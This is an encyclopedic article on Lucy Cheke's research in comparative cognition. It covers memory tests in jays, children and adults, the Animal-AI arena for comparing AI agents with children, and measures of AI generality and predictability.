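# Lucy Cheke's research, from animal memory to the cognitive evaluation of AI

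## Testing memory in jays, children and adults, to 2017

Lucy Cheke is an experimental psychologist at the University of Cambridge. She works in comparative cognition, the study of how different species learn, remember and decide, and how to compare them fairly. Her early research was on memory in food-storing birds, young children and adults. She later began testing AI systems as well, including through work on Animal-AI, a simulated arena where AI agents take tests modelled on animal experiments.

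Official pages give Cheke different titles, mostly because the pages date from different years. She received her doctorate from Cambridge in 2012. BlueSci's *A day in the life a scientist with wings* describes her as a former PhD student of Nicola Clayton, who studies cognition in birds of the crow family. By 2013 she held a Junior Research Fellowship at Girton College. The OECD's 2021 speaker biography, *Lucy Cheke*, lists her as a Lecturer who had recently become director of Kinds of Intelligence, a research programme at Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI). The OECD's 2022 biography, also titled *Lucy Cheke*, lists her as an Associate Professor and still director. The university appointed her Professor of Experimental Psychology from 1 October 2024, according to the Cambridge University Reporter's *Notices by the General Board* (2024). *Kinds of intelligence*,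 an undated and probably later CFI page, lists her as an Associate Fellow, and Henry Shevlin and John Burden as the programme's co-directors.

Episodic memory is memory for particular events in one's own past; in humans it comes with a sense of reliving them. Nobody can observe a memory directly, so Cheke has to infer what a bird or child remembers from behaviour, such as digging in a tray or pointing at a pot. A control condition changes one factor in a test so that researchers can rule out a rival explanation of success. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability that its users say it measures.

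### Scrub jays and rotting worms

Scrub jays hide food and come back for it later, which biologists call caching. In 1998 Clayton and the psychologist Anthony Dickinson used this habit to test whether the birds remember what they hid, where they hid it and how long ago. Worsfold, Clayton and Cheke (2025) describe the procedure in *Revisiting episodic-like memory in scrub jays*. A bird received either waxworms or peanuts and could hide them in an ice-cube tray while a cover blocked a second tray. After 120 hours the bird received the other food and could hide it in the second tray. Four hours later it could search both trays. By then the first food had been hidden for 124 hours and the second for 4.

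Jays prefer waxworms to peanuts, but waxworms rot. During training, the birds found that both foods were still good after 4 hours, but that only the peanuts were good after 124 hours. For the test, the experimenters removed all the food so that the birds could not search by smell. The birds searched the worm tray when the worms would have been 4 hours old, and the peanut tray when the worms would have been 124 hours old. Only birds that had experienced rotten worms behaved this way.

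The birds' choice depended on every part of the memory. A bird that remembered which food lay in which tray, but not how long ago it had hidden the food, would go for the worms every time, while one that remembered the time but not the contents would have no reason to choose either tray. The birds also could not know, while hiding food, how long they would be away, so they had to judge its freshness when they came back. Clayton and Dickinson called this ability "episodic-like" memory, meaning memory shown by behaviour to combine what happened, where and when, with no claim about conscious experience. The suffix is there because no behavioural test can reveal whether a jay relives anything.

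Critics could still explain the result in simpler ways, and over the following years Clayton, Dickinson and colleagues varied the experiment to meet them:

- Perhaps the birds had a general liking for one food and no memory of what each cache held. A 1999 experiment separated the two.
- Perhaps they judged "when" by how familiar a tray seemed. Another experiment that year ruled out relative familiarity as a substitute for a sense of elapsed time.
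- Perhaps they had learned to forget the perishable caches. Later work by de Kort and colleagues counted against this, because jays were equally accurate with foods that ripened over time and so became worth recovering later.
- Perhaps plain associative learning, the gradual linking of a place with a reward, was enough. Clayton, Yu and Dickinson set up a case in which associative learning and memory for the caching event predicted searches in different places, and the simpler account fell short.

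One objection survived because the apparatus had only two trays. Thomas Suddendorf and Michael Corballis argued that a fading memory might produce the whole pattern. Suppose a jay likes worms so much that it remembers their location especially well, and suppose this memory decays. After a short delay, the jay searches accurately, in the worm tray. After a long delay, it searches inaccurately and often ends up in the peanut tray, the only other option. Jays given access to trays nearly always search somewhere, so with two trays, avoiding one can't be distinguished from choosing the other.

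Worsfold and colleagues tested this in an experiment that ran from September 2013 to October 2014 but was not published until 2025. They gave each bird four trays. The bird hid waxworms in one and pine nuts in another, in two consecutive 15-minute periods, while the other two stayed under clear lids as controls. After 4 or 76 hours, the researchers uncovered all four trays. If a long delay only made the bird's memory less precise, it should search every tray, including those that never held food. If it remembered that the worms had spoiled, it should shift its searches to the pine nuts. Using four trays instead of two also cut the probability of choosing the right tray first by chance from 0.5 to 0.25.

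That change matters a good deal here because only four of the 11 jays completed the training and both tests. The rest would not hide both foods, stopped caching or did not engage with the task, often because they had fixed caching habits or disliked the trays. After the short delay, all four birds went to the worm tray first. The probability of this happening by chance is 1 in 256 with four trays (p = 0.004) but 1 in 16 with two, which would not meet the usual threshold of 0.05. The published p-value, below 0.001, is too small. The paper is also inconsistent about this result, giving four of four birds in the passage on first searches but three of four in the passage on the timeline of searching. If three is right, the probability of doing at least as well by chance is about 1 in 20 with four trays, which makes the result borderline.

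After the long delay, one bird began its search with the pine nuts, one with the worms and two with the control trays. Four other jays had completed only a long-delay test. With them included, three of the eight birds began with the pine nuts, two with the worms and three with the control trays. Taken alone, this spread is roughly what Suddendorf and Corballis would predict.

The results fit the original claim better when every search over the 20-minute recovery period is counted. The birds searched the worm tray most after 4 hours and the pine-nut tray most after 76 hours, and they searched the control trays least both times. In the first three minutes, the increase in searching outside the worm tray was in the pine-nut tray and not the control trays, which would not happen if the birds' memory had merely blurred. But these are differences in averages over four animals, and the statistical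 interaction between tray and delay, which would show a switch from one food to the other, was far from significant (p = 0.27 for the whole period).

The clearest result concerned how the birds searched. A jay would either poke its beak straight down into one cell of the tray or swipe an open beak across the surface. Worsfold and colleagues reasoned that a poke was more likely to be an attempt to retrieve a particular item, and a swipe more likely to be exploration. Pokes showed a significant interaction between tray and delay (p = 0.008), with a stronger preference for the worm tray after the short delay, but swipes did not (p = 0.39). Swipes also became more common after the long delay, as would be expected if the birds were less sure where to dig. Search accuracy showed a similar pattern, but it was not significant. After 4 hours, 54% of searches in the worm tray hit a cell that had held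 a worm, compared with 24% after 76 hours, while accuracy in the pine-nut tray rose from 40% to 59%.

Four birds are enough to show that some jays adjust their searching to the contents and age of their caches, and that separating pokes from swipes is workable and probably worth doing. The study cannot show how common the ability is among scrub jays, especially because seven of the 11 birds dropped out and each remaining bird was tested only once at each delay. Some of the statistical tests could not have reached significance whatever the birds did. With four animals, the paired comparison of cached and control trays could not give a p-value below 0.068, which is the value it gave. The poke result needs replicating in a new sample, because it is one significant finding among many comparisons and the team drew the distinction while coding the birds' behaviour. Worsfold and colleagues think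 their data add confidence to the findings of earlier experiments, but the main evidence for episodic-like memory in jays still comes from those experiments.

Cheke applied the same kind of reasoning to causal understanding. In Aesop's fable, a thirsty crow drops stones into a pitcher to raise the water, and researchers had turned the story into a test for real crows and jays. A subject may succeed because it understands why the water rises, or because it has learned that a certain action brings the reward closer. For *How Do Children Solve Aesop's Fable?* (2012), Cheke, Loissel and Clayton gave children aged 4 to 10 the same tasks as the birds. According to the University of Cambridge's *Aesop's Fable*, one task hid the mechanism under an opaque surface, so that what happened looked counter-intuitive. Knowing how water behaves does not help with that task, so a subject can learn only from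 the link between action and reward. Children aged 5 to 7 performed much like the birds overall, while those aged 8 and over succeeded on every task from the first trial. Neither the children nor the jays could work out how the hidden mechanism operated, but the children, unlike the jays, could still learn to succeed at that task.

### Whether different memory tests measure one ability

A jay cannot describe its memories, so researchers who study birds rely on what-where-when tests, which a subject can pass only by combining an item's identity, its place and the time it was put there. Researchers who study people mostly use other tests, such as recalling a list of words. Both groups say they are studying episodic memory, or something like it. In her doctoral thesis, *Episodic cognition* (2012), Cheke examined whether they are studying the same thing. She reasoned that if the tests all measure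 one ability, then the same species should pass them, children should start passing them at the same age, adults' scores should correlate, and damage to the relevant brain areas should lower scores on all of them.

The predictions were only partly correct. Eurasian jays, which had not taken these tests before, did well on a test of planning for a future need, but their what-where-when results were equivocal. Higher scores on the memory tests even tended to go with lower scores on the planning test. Cheke concluded that the memory tests overlap but are not equivalent.

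For *Do different tests of episodic memory produce consistent results in human adults?*, published in 2013, Cheke and Clayton gave 77 Cambridge undergraduates three tests in one session. The what-where-when test was a computer game about a pirate. Players hid gold and silver coins around an island in two sittings, then learned that gold left out overnight would vanish, and had to mark where they had put the gold coins from the first sitting. In the free-recall test, they had to recall as many as possible of 28 words they had heard about half an hour before. The last test consisted of 11 unexpected questions about details of the game they had no reason to memorise, such as the colour of the pirate's shirt.

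What-where-when scores correlated with free recall at r = 0.233, which means the two tests shared about 5% of their variation. What-where-when scores had no linear relation to scores on the unexpected questions (r = −0.024). The relation was curved, with middling scorers in the coin game doing best on the questions and those at the top and bottom doing worse. Free recall and the unexpected questions showed no reliable relation. Cheke and Clayton suggest that deliberate strategies may explain the curve. A player can prepare for a test of coin locations, for instance by hiding coins in a fixed order, but this doesn't help with a surprise question about birds on a beach.

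Alternatively, the correlations may have been weak because the tests were noisy. A test that ranks the same people differently on different days cannot correlate strongly with anything, even a second test of the same ability. Cheke and Clayton raise this possibility. They could not measure the reliability of their tests, and they note that standard verbal recall tests reach only 0.6 to 0.7, where 1 is perfect consistency. The usual correction divides the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two tests' reliabilities. If both reliabilities were 0.65, a correlation of 0.233 would become about 0.36. Noise of that size would therefore explain some of the weakness, but most of it would remain, and a correlation of −0.024 would still be negative.

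The word test may have measured different abilities in different people. Among students who said they had used episodic strategies, such as picturing the words or hearing the experimenter's voice again, its correlation with the what-where-when test was 0.514. Among those who relied on other methods, such as sorting the words into categories, the correlation was −0.344 and not significant, though both subgroups were small.

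In *The six blind men and the elephant*, Cheke and Clayton (2015) examined the same question in 106 children aged 3 to 6. The children named eight pictures and later recalled them, once freely and once with category cues such as "animals". Sixty-eight of them also hid plastic coins in a toy forest and a toy town, then had to find the ones that "Mr. Crow" had not stolen. A week later, the children answered unexpected questions about all these games.

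Older children did better on every test, so the scores could correlate simply because they all improve with age. Height and running speed also increase between 3 and 6, and would correlate with memory scores for the same reason. Cheke and Clayton therefore recalculated each correlation with age held constant.

| Pair of tests | Correlation | With age held constant |
|---|---|---|
| Free recall and cued recall | 0.544 | 0.312 |
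| Cued recall and unexpected questions | 0.422 | 0.066 |
| Free recall and unexpected questions | 0.396 | 0.105 |
| Cued recall and what-where-when | 0.323 | 0.205 |
| Free recall and what-where-when | 0.172 | 0.048 |
| Unexpected questions and what-where-when | 0.085 | 0.001 |

Only the first pair remained significant, and those two tests are nearly the same task. But Cheke and Clayton also ran a principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of scores that captures the most variation. In the 68 children who took all four tests, a single component explained 47.9% of the variance, compared with about 25% if the tests were unrelated. They took this as a sign that the tests had something in common, enough to justify building them into one battery.

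The component is somewhat suspect because it correlated with age at 0.699. Much of what the four tests share may be general development, such as better language, longer attention and more confidence with an unfamiliar adult. The what-where-when test contributed least to the component, and dropping that test made the correlation with age slightly stronger.

The low correlations and the shared component both matter for construct validity, but they have different implications. Because the correlations are low, a score on any one of these tests is weak evidence about performance on the others, so researchers should not report it as a measure of "episodic memory" without saying which test produced it. The shared component means the tests may still have a common core, though that core might be something other than memory. The results also affect how to interpret the jay experiments, because jays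 pass a what-where-when test, and in people that kind of test is only loosely related to the other measures. It is safer to credit the birds with binding content, place and time than with episodic memory as a whole.

### Patterns of scores in ageing and obesity

Cheke and Clayton had argued for using a battery of tests rather than any single "true" one. The Treasure-Hunt Task, which Cheke, Simons and Clayton (2016) introduced in *Higher body mass index is associated with episodic memory deficits*, partly meets that aim. Participants hide pictures of food around a scene on a computer screen on two pretend days. They then put each item back where they hid it on a given day, which requires remembering what, where and when together. Separate tests then measure memory for locations, items and order individually. The researchers meant the task to show which parts of memory are impaired in a given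 group, and how badly.

Cheke (2016), in *What–where–when memory and encoding strategies in healthy aging*, gave the task to 18 adults aged 19 to 29 and 23 aged 60 to 77. The older group did much worse on the combined test and on order, with differences of 1.3 and 1.43 standard deviations. The differences on items and locations were small and not significant. The separate scores suggest a specific problem with time and with linking time to objects, which a single total would not have shown. A statistical model supports this interpretation, since age had no significant direct effect on the combined score once the model accounted for the effect of order memory.

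The obesity study found a different profile on the same task. Among 50 adults aged 18 to 35, those with a higher body mass index scored lower on the item, location and order tests and on the combined test. After Cheke and colleagues adjusted for age, sex and education, the three separate deficits remained, but the combined one was no longer statistically significant. Both groups would look "worse at remembering" on a total score, and a clinician or researcher would have no reason to suspect different causes. The OECD's 2022 biography of Cheke describes her emphasis as the "pattern, rather than sum, of performance", an idea that carries over to later work on ability profiles of AI systems.

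In the ageing study, older and younger adults were equally likely to hide items systematically, for example by putting everything from the first day on the left and everything from the second on the right. Older adults who did this more often scored higher on the combined test (r = 0.54), but there was no such link among younger adults. Earlier research had suggested that older people seldom adopt good memory strategies unless someone instructs them to. Cheke's explanation is that arranging objects in a scene takes less attention than organising them in the head.

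Cheke pointed out that the tests behind the profile differed in format. In the tests for items and locations, people only had to recognise what they had seen, whereas in the combined test they had to reproduce a location with little help. Older adults tend to do worse with fewer cues, so part of the pattern might come from the format of the tests rather than from any special difficulty with time. Losing data from two of the four sessions also made the scores less precise. Cheke recommended that future studies use later versions of the task, which give the same amount of help at retrieval in every test.

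## Animal tests for artificial agents, 2018 to 2025

In the chapter *Mapping Intelligence* (2018), one of her first publications with the CFI, Cheke and many co-authors proposed an atlas for comparing people, animals and AI systems. Such a comparison needs tests that all three can take. Most tests for people depend on language, and many of the best-known AI tests at the time were single games, such as chess or Go. Animal researchers had spent a century designing tests for subjects that cannot follow spoken instructions or explain their answers.

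Cheke gave another reason for borrowing these tests in a talk for the OECD with Marta Halina, a philosopher of science at Cambridge, and Matthew Crosby, an AI researcher. *"Low-Level" Cognitive Skills* starts with the ordinary task of putting down a cup, which involves deciding where it should go, how to get there and what to do about obstacles. Adults hardly differ in such skills, so tests that rank adults reveal little about these abilities, and most research on them concerns animals and young children. But people depend on these skills all day, at work and at home, and an AI system that does well at something adults find hard may still lack them.

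### How the arena works

*The Animal-AI Environment* (Beyret, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, 2019) introduced Animal-AI, which works like a video game that a person or an AI system can play. Cheke was one of the paper's six authors, along with Halina and Crosby, and Cambridge's Centre for Human-Inspired Artificial Intelligence lists her as a co-director of the Animal-AI initiative.

The player, or "agent", is a ball in a square arena 40 times as wide as itself. At each step it can move forwards or backwards, turn left or right, combine a movement with a turn, or do nothing, which makes nine possible actions. It receives its own speed and a picture of what is in front of it. Experimenters build every test from opaque or transparent walls and tunnels, ramps, and boxes and blocks that the agent can push. They can also turn off the lights, which blanks the picture.

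Green and yellow balls stand for food, and touching a green one ends the test. An agent that touches a red ball or a red patch of floor loses points and the test ends, while on an orange patch it loses points for as long as it stays there. The agent also loses a little reward at every step. This imitates hunger, since laboratories often withhold food from animals before an experiment so that they will look for it quickly.

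The organisers of the Animal-AI Olympics, a 2019 competition, gave developers the arena and all the objects but kept the tests secret. An agent that has practised on thousands of similar mazes may have learned habits that work only in those mazes, and testing it on more of them would not reveal this. Animal researchers, too, are usually interested in how a subject behaves the first time it meets a particular kind of maze. But unlike a new agent, an animal arrives at the laboratory already able to walk around obstacles and push things. Agents could learn these basics by training with the objects, without learning the answers to the tests.

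### The competition and the comparison with children

The competition had 300 tests, each in three versions, arranged in ten levels. It drew about 60 entries, mostly deep reinforcement learning systems, which learn by trial and error what actions bring reward. The agent Trrrrr won and ironbar came second. Both were very good at reaching food when nothing complicated stood in the way. In *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation*, Burden, Voudouris and colleagues (2023) identified 69 tests that simple goal-directed behaviour could solve, and both agents passed 99% of them.

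Agents did much worse when the food went out of sight. In their OECD slides, Cheke and colleagues report that the best agent solved 25.6% of the 90 tests of object permanence, the understanding that a hidden thing still exists. The top ten agents solved 8.6%, presumably on average. Cheke and colleagues concluded that no agent had demonstrated object permanence.

These scores were hard to interpret without knowing how people would do in the same arena. In *Direct Human-AI Comparison in the Animal-AI Environment*, Voudouris, Crosby and colleagues (2022) gave 40 of the tests, four from each level, to children aged 6 to 10, who played online at home. On average, the 52 children in the final sample earned 61% of the available points, and the 30 competition agents earned 34%. According to the author statement, Cheke contributed to the concept, the design and the analysis or interpretation, while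 Konstantinos Voudouris collected the data and wrote the paper.

The table's last column gives the probability that a randomly chosen agent outscored a randomly chosen child, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 would mean that neither group tended to outscore the other.

| Level | What the tests involve | Agent outscores child |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Food retrieval | Reaching food in an open arena | 0.35 |
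| 2. Preferences | Choosing the better of several visible rewards | 0.43 |
| 3. Static obstacles | Getting round or over walls and ramps | 0.03 |
| 4. Avoidance | Reaching food without touching danger zones | 0.17 |
| 5. Spatial reasoning | Working out where food is from where it is not | 0.13 |
| 6. Generalisation | Earlier tests with new colours or shapes | 0.10 |
| 7. Internal modelling | Earlier tests with the lights going out | 0.19 |
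| 8. Object permanence | Finding food that has gone out of sight | 0.05 |
| 9. Numerosity | Choosing the larger number of rewards | 0.14 |
| 10. Causal reasoning | Using objects as tools to free the food | 0.25 |

The difference was significant at every level except the first two. The relatively high figure for level 10 is due as much to the children's poor performance as to any success by the agents.

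The two best agents, Trrrrr and ironbar, failed in ways that a total score would hide. When food lay behind a transparent block, both drove into the block and kept pushing. Trrrrr solved one detour around a fence but failed another that differed only in where the agent and the food started. In two tests that rewarded waiting for a better prize, ironbar passed one and Trrrrr passed the other, so neither seems to have had a general ability to wait. Training history also affected behavior. Trrrrr's developers had rewarded it for gaining height, and in one test it circled on a ramp instead of looking for food that had dropped into a hole.

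Both groups had advantages in the comparison. The children had twice as long for each test, could practise first and could learn from one test to the next. The agents received an exact reading of their own speed, which probably helped when the lights went out. The researchers also excluded any player that did badly on the simplest level, which removed 24 of 54 agents but only 7 of 59 children, so the remaining agents were a more select group. The differences at levels 3 and 8 are too large for these factors to explain, but they apply to the 2019 entrants, not to AI systems in general.

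### A worked example: does the agent know the ball is still there?

Suppose a green ball rolls to the left and disappears behind a wall. An agent with object permanence should go behind the wall to get it. But Burden and colleagues point out that neither success nor failure shows whether an agent has object permanence. An agent might keep track of the ball but steer so badly that it runs out of time. Another might have no understanding of hidden objects but find the ball because going forwards and then left had earned it rewards before.

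Voudouris, Donnelly and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating object permanence in embodied agents using the animal-AI environment*, introduced a large battery of arenas to separate such explanations. Voudouris, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Object Permanence in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, a study on which Cheke was also an author, used three kinds of task from it, each with a control version that keeps the ball in view:

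- **Cup task.** The ball drops into one of three walled areas, each with its own ramp. The agent can get into an area but not out again, so it has only one choice. In the control, the walls are transparent or missing.
- **Grid task.** From the top of a large ramp, the agent watches the ball fall into one of 4, 8 or 12 holes. In the control, the holes are too shallow to hide it.
- **Chick task.** The agent cannot move while the ball rolls from the centre of the arena to one side and ends up behind a wall. In the control, the ball stays visible. The design comes from an experiment with young chicks.

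An agent that fails a control has some other problem, such as poor steering, so its failures with a hidden ball are not evidence about object permanence.

The controls alone do not rule out one shortcut. In the Cup and Grid tasks, an agent could succeed by heading for the place where it last saw the ball, which requires memory for a place but no understanding that the ball still exists. Some Chick arenas prevent this shortcut from working by using a blackout. The lights go out while the ball is equally far from both sides, and the ball has gone by the time they come back on. Heading for the place where it last saw the ball would now take the agent to an empty spot in the middle. To choose the correct side, the agent must use the direction in which the ball was rolling, or work out that only one of the walls could be hiding it.

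Another shortcut, going behind the biggest wall, solves many Chick arenas. It fails in the Cup task, where the three walls are equally wide, and in the Grid task, which has no walls. The tasks are therefore much more informative together than separately. But an agent that switched between the two shortcuts could still pass a good part of the set. Burden and colleagues' statistical model also failed to detect simulated agents that mimicked object permanence with rules such as going to the last-seen location.

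The 2024 study tested 30 children aged 4 to 7 and ten trained agents. Five agents used PPO, a standard learning method that adjusts behaviour directly to earn more reward. The other five used Dreamer-v3, which also learns to predict how its surroundings will change. For comparison, the researchers added agents that acted at random and a hand-written agent that approached any ball in view, avoided red zones and went round walls, but had no memory. The table gives the percentage of arenas passed. It includes the trained agent with the highest overall score, a Dreamer agent that had trained on all the basic and control arenas.

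| Task | Ball | Children | Dreamer-v3 | Memoryless agent | Random agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cup | Visible | 47 | 1 | 42 | 13 |
| Cup | Hidden | 61 | 0 | 11 | 7 |
| Grid | Visible | 71 | 70 | 58 | 9 |
| Grid | Hidden | 69 | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| Chick | Visible | 71 | 41 | 68 | 7 |
| Chick | Hidden | 68 | 21 | 49 | 3 |

The Grid task gives the clearest result. Dreamer found the visible ball about as often as the children did, so it could see, steer and drop into the correct hole. When the ball was hidden, its success rate fell to 6%, while the children's barely changed. Some of that drop could have come from meeting unfamiliar arenas, because this agent had practised on the control arenas that the researchers later used to test it. However, another Dreamer agent, which had trained on a sample of the hidden-ball arenas, also scored only 6% on the hidden Grid task, which makes this explanation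 less likely.

In the Cup task, Dreamer failed almost every time even with the ball in plain view, so its failures with the hidden ball are not evidence about object permanence. Without the visible-ball control, they would have been counted as evidence. The children's lower score with the visible ball probably means little, since they played only one such arena and the difference was not significant.

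Voudouris and colleagues concluded that only the children showed robust object permanence, but said this finding applied only to the training they had used. That limit is important because their agents trained for between 2 and 10 million steps, whereas Trrrrr had trained for 70 million.

### Newer agents and language models

By 2025 the arena had buttons, food dispensers, signs and rewards that gain or lose value over time. *The Animal-AI Environment* (Voudouris, Slater and colleagues, 2025), the journal paper on this version, also reports how newer learning methods did on the competition's tests. The team trained Dreamer-v3 and PPO for 25 million steps on one version of each of the 300 tests, then tested them on all three versions. Dreamer-v3 would have come 25th in a field of 64 and PPO 61st, one place below an agent acting at random. The 2019 winners did far better without having seen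 the tests. Length of training cannot fully explain the gap, because ironbar had trained for only 20 million steps. The developers' choice of training arenas and their changes to the learning method may have mattered more.

In *A little less conversation, a little more action, please*, Mecattaf, Slater and colleagues (2024) tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro on the same 40 tests that the children had taken. Cheke and Voudouris were joint senior authors. The language models had not been trained in the arena. Each model received a picture and replied with a short script, such as an instruction to turn 90 degrees and go forward ten units. The program carried out the script and sent back a new picture. Each model tried every test three times, with at most 30 scripts per attempt.

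The models passed some tests at levels 1 and 2 and occasional ones at levels 5, 6 and 8. The children did better at every level, and no model beat the ten best competition agents. In a second experiment, the researchers showed the models a worked solution to an arena before testing them on the first three levels. The example made little difference overall, but GPT-4o improved enough at level 3 to reach the lower end of the children's range.

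It is hard to tell how much of the models' failure was due to poor physical reasoning and how much to clumsy control. The children could adjust their course continuously, but a model received no pictures while its script was running, so one that turned 180 degrees would never see food lying halfway round. Models often lined up almost correctly, narrowly missed the food and had to turn back. Mecattaf and colleagues acknowledge that steering may have been harder than the reasoning on some tests, and suggest training models on simple navigation first. Visible-ball controls like those in the object-permanence study would also help show which failures remain when the reasoning is easy.

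All three models are now well out of date. The nearest recent evidence comes from *WorldLeague* (2026), which tested 13 AI systems on a different set of tasks in physical scenes. Claude Fable 5.2 had the best overall score, 28.58 out of 100, and fully achieved its goal in 13 of 60 tasks. Physical tasks remain difficult for a leading model, but these results can't be compared directly with the children's scores and don't show how the model would do in Animal-AI.

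### Does the arena test what the laboratory tested?

Turning an experiment into a video game may change what it measures. In the laboratory, human infants can pull a string to get a reward at about 42 weeks, and gorilla infants at about 26 weeks, but children aged 6 to 10 mostly failed the equivalent string-pulling test in Animal-AI. Voudouris and colleagues suggest that the game itself was the obstacle. The agent cannot pull, so the player has to push a large hook, either facing away from the food or moving backwards, and cannot see the whole scene at once.

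Gaming experience also seems to have mattered, since the children's results fell into two loose groups associated with how often they played joystick games. The study found no clear effect of age, but its table gives identical averages for ages 6 and 8, and for ages 7 and 10, which looks like a copying error. In the later object-permanence study, success rose from 68% at age 4 to 86% at age 7, but only three of the children were 7.

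The children's data are also the best reply to the objection. At least six children solved each of the 40 tests, so none of them was impossible in the arena. Researchers can now compare an agent with children who faced the same screen and the same awkward hook, instead of assuming that a task is easy for people because it looks easy. These comparisons are sound, but they do not show that an agent that passes an Animal-AI test has the ability that an animal showed in the original experiment. Showing this would require animals to play the game too, which is practical, since chimpanzees have already searched for hidden fruit in a different virtual world.

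### What artificial agents offer animal research

Work with artificial agents can also inform animal research. Researchers can rebuild an animal experiment in the arena, see which kinds of agent pass it, and use the results to design a better experiment for animals. Unlike with a jay, they can also reset an agent and train it again with a different history.

The memoryless agent, which only approached visible balls and went round walls, passed 49% of the Chick arenas with a hidden ball, against 3% for agents acting at random. Anyone who used random behaviour as the baseline would have wrongly credited it with object permanence. An animal that beat chance on a similar test might also be doing no more than following such simple rules. Researchers can set a stricter baseline by writing a simple agent of this kind before they test any animals.

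Tests on agents also show how much a result can depend on training. Voudouris and colleagues adapted the operant chamber, in which an animal learns to press a lever for food, so that an artificial agent had to press a button. Dreamer-v3 learned to do this, and did better when it began training directly in front of the button and started further away in later stages. PPO never learned the full task from scratch, and staged training helped it solve only some arenas. Animal trainers have long used the same gradual method, and a subject that fails without it may have the ability but lack the right training.

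Episodic-like memory is another obvious candidate for testing in artificial agents. A what-where-when test like the ones scrub jays passed would need rewards that decay or ripen. A project led from the London School of Economics aims to build episodic-memory tests in Animal-AI, but Voudouris and colleagues did not list any among the ready-made tasks they described in early 2025.

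## Measuring generality and predicting performance, 2021 to 2026

An Animal-AI score shows how an agent did on one set of arenas. Cheke has also worked with psychologists and computer scientists on the broader problem of using such scores to estimate a system's abilities well enough to predict its results on tests it has not taken. José Hernández-Orallo, a computer scientist at the Universitat Politècnica de València and the CFI, is a central figure in this work. The work led to *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026), a paper in *Nature* that tested the approach on 15 language models.

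### Capability and generality

People often use "general intelligence" to mean both capability and generality. In *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* (2021), Hernández-Orallo, Loe, Cheke and two colleagues proposed measuring them separately. Capability is the level of difficulty a subject can reach, and generality is how consistently it succeeds on tasks below that level. A savant may have high capability and low generality, while an assistant that can do many simple tasks but no hard ones has the reverse.

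Psychologists usually study general intelligence through the *g* factor, a statistical summary of the tendency for people who do well on one mental test to do well on others. The *g* factor describes a group, so it changes with the group's members. This is a serious problem when studying AI systems, because anyone can add a hundred copies of one unusual program to the sample. The 2021 measures need only one subject's results and the difficulty of each task.

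Let ψ(h) be the proportion of tasks of difficulty h that the subject solves. Then:

- Capability: Ψ = ∫ ψ(h) dh, the area under the curve of success against difficulty.
- Spread: S = √(2M − Ψ²), where M = ∫ h·ψ(h) dh.
- Generality: Γ = 1/S.

M grows when the subject succeeds at higher difficulties. If a subject solves everything up to difficulty Ψ and nothing beyond it, M is Ψ²/2, so the spread is zero. Failing an easier task and solving a harder one instead increases the spread.

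Suppose six tasks each cover one unit of the difficulty scale, with the easiest running from 0 to 1 and the hardest from 5 to 6. Agent A solves the three easiest tasks, and agent B solves the first, fourth and sixth. Both have a capability of 3. For A, M is 0.5 + 1.5 + 2.5 = 4.5, which gives a spread of √(9 − 9) = 0 and infinite generality. For B, M is 0.5 + 3.5 + 5.5 = 9.5, which gives a spread of √(19 − 9), or about 3.16, and a generality of about 0.32.

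Infinite values are awkward to average, so Hernández-Orallo and colleagues also defined a normalised generality that runs from −1 to 1. A subject that succeeds equally often at every difficulty scores 0. Agent A scores 1, and agent B scores below 0 because it succeeds slightly more often on harder tasks.

They applied the measures to existing results from people, animals and machines, including these:

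| Test | Subjects | Mean normalised generality | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting dots in a maze | 496 people | 0.31 | 0.03 |
| Continuing a series of letters | 48 people, 12 programs | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| Recognising distorted objects | People, macaques, neural networks | 0.54 | 0.92 |
| Remembering odours | 10 rats | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Physical reasoning | 53 orangutans | 0.74 | 0.13 |
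| Primate Cognition Test Battery | Humans, chimpanzees, orangutans | 0.91 | 0.14 |
| Classifying irises, by similarity to other species | 419 programs | 0.75 | −0.32 |
| Classifying irises, by number of distinctions needed | 419 programs | 0.84 | 0.11 |

On the letter series, two programs that looked for arithmetic progressions had high capability but lower generality than most of the people. They solved some hard series that followed such a progression but failed simple ones that followed another rule. The rats also had low generality. Their accuracy fell gradually, which casts doubt on the idea that a rat remembers perfectly up to a fixed limit and then fails. Researchers often score this test as if there were such a limit, by counting correct choices until the first error.

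Charles Spearman, who discovered the *g* factor, also proposed that it is weaker among more able people. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues looked for an equivalent fall in generality as capability rises and found little sign of one. The iris task showed the clearest negative correlation, but it disappeared when they measured difficulty differently. The choice of difficulty scale also changed which program ranked as the most general.

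That sensitivity is the measure's main weakness. Mean scores in different rows are not comparable, because each test has its own scale. For the orangutans and the primate battery, difficulty was based on other subjects' scores, which builds in some agreement between difficulty and success. The measure also misses any gap the test does not cover. A program that solves every easy maze and no hard one has perfect generality on mazes, regardless of how it would perform on tasks with letters.

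### Several abilities at once

An agent with perfect generality is easy to predict, since it solves every task up to a certain difficulty and none above it. But tasks can be hard for different reasons, and a single difficulty scale cannot show why an agent failed. From 2021 to 2023 the US defence research agency DARPA funded RECOG-AI, a project on measuring the capabilities of AI systems. In 2023 Burden and colleagues, including Cheke, published the Bayesian method that they had tried on the Animal-AI competition results. It estimates several capabilities at once from a system's results on test items whose demands are known.

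Suppose a self-driving car fails on a foggy road with sharp bends. It may see poorly or steer poorly. If it then passes the same bends in clear weather and fails on a straight road in fog, poor vision is the better explanation. Suppose also that these are the only two explanations, that they start out equally likely, and that a car passes 90% of tests within its abilities and 10% of the rest. The first failure leaves the odds even. The pass on clear bends makes poor vision nine times as likely as poor steering, and the failure on the straight road raises the odds to 81 to 1. The car's chance of passing another straight road in fog is then about 11%.

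Burden and colleagues' model covers many possible levels of each capability instead of two explanations, so it also shows how uncertain each estimate is. But, as Zhou and colleagues point out, experts have to label every item by hand and work out how the capabilities combine.

*Predictable AI* (2023), which Cheke co-authored, argued that people need to know before a system acts whether it will perform a particular task correctly and safely. A user or a second AI model could make this prediction. The paper also argued that predictability should take priority over better average performance in high-stakes uses. An operator who knows where a system will fail can avoid using it for those tasks, but a higher average doesn't help them identify the remaining failures.

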